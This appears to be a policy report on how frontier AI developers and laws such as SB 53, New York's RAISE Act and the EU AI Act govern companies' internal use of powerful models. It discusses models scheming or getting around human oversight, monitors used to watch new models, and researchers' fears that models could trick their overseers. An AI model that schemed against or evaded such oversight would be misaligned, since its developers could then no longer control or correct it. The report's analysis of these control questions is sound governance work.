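When a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, the company has duties that apply before any release, as its handling of Astra showed. Anthropic relies more on publishing its reasoning in Risk Reports. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers can also see some of the text that Anthropic removes from the public versions.

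Such reports can come late. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after it began using the model internally. Outsiders could use the analysis to judge what Anthropic did next, but not to question its decision to start using the model.

Laws cover internal use unevenly. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that developers' published frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased weights. Under the act, developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

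*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, the European rules and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

| Rule | How it covers internal use | What regulators get |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company | Confidential summaries every quarter, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
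| RAISE Act | Nearly the same, but only for models with a connection to New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| Proposed federal law | Developers must cooperate with testing, but the ban on deploying without complying applies only to outside release | Code, training data and weights on request |

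Neither state law defines "extensively". A company could start with ten researchers trying a model and end with the model writing most of its code, with no obvious point at which the duty begins. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single adjustment seemed worth reporting.

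European law is less clear about internal use. The Act mainly covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market. Kwon and Casper point to an introductory passage that treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They think this would cover most serious internal use. They also say that regulators would mainly get a general framework for internal systems, because the Code requires detailed model reports only for models placed on the market. But if the introductory passage applies, those reports should arguably be due for internal models too, and regulators have not yet settled the question.

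A more basic weakness is that the state laws provide no independent way to check what a company reports about its internal models. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, have inspectors on site. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report concerns, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. Even a protected employee has to recognise a problem and be willing to risk their career by reporting it.

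### Whether to run the full model at all

Companies need to run the full model to measure its abilities and test safeguards against it. Running it can also uncover security flaws. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found two previously unknown flaws in the software it was attacking, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. These uses justify some access, but not unlimited access for every employee. Some safety work does not need the newest model. For example, Anthropic used the older Opus 4.6 as its main monitor for Mythos Preview.

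Supporters of internal use also point to competitors. In February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections. That is a reason to keep doing research, but not a reason for the research to have weaker controls than a product.

Stix and colleagues want companies to assess a model before using it internally, as they would before releasing it. They recommend testing whether the model schemes, that is, secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They also propose a board to approve internal uses, a team to supervise them, confidential reports to governments, and joint emergency plans. They base their approach on how other dangerous materials are regulated. Rules on pathogens and new chemicals, for instance, restrict who may handle them inside a laboratory,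 whether or not anyone plans to sell them.

The Hugging Face intrusion strongly supports this view, if "the same bar" means the same level of risk and not the same safeguards. A researcher measuring how well a model writes exploits has to switch off the classifiers that would block that output. The laboratory then needs another safeguard, such as a sealed network, which would be impractical for ordinary customers.

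Some people who work on these models doubt that such controls will be enough. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher warned that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Because the sources are anonymous, her report cannot show how widely staff share these views.

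Staff and outside researchers were also debating whether to keep future frontier models entirely internal. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* notes that other researchers see internal use as a considerable risk in itself. Their objection is a good one. If staff want to withhold a model because they cannot control it, using it to write the company's own code does not solve the problem. Keeping a model internal makes more sense when the main danger is misuse by customers.

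OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the objection, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited a recent delay to pretraining as an example.

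A ban on running the full model until controls exist would prevent insider misuse and harmful actions by the model. It would not prevent theft unless the company also moved the weights offline or deleted them, because a thief can copy weights that nobody is using. The company also couldn't find out whether new controls work without running the model. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra are a reasonable compromise, because they stopped the work that lacked protection and allowed the rest. They would be more convincing if an outside inspector had confirmed which work belonged in each group. A developer that suspects a new model has crossed a threshold could start with short tests on a sealed network, and give the model internet access or company work only after an inspector has checked the monitoring.
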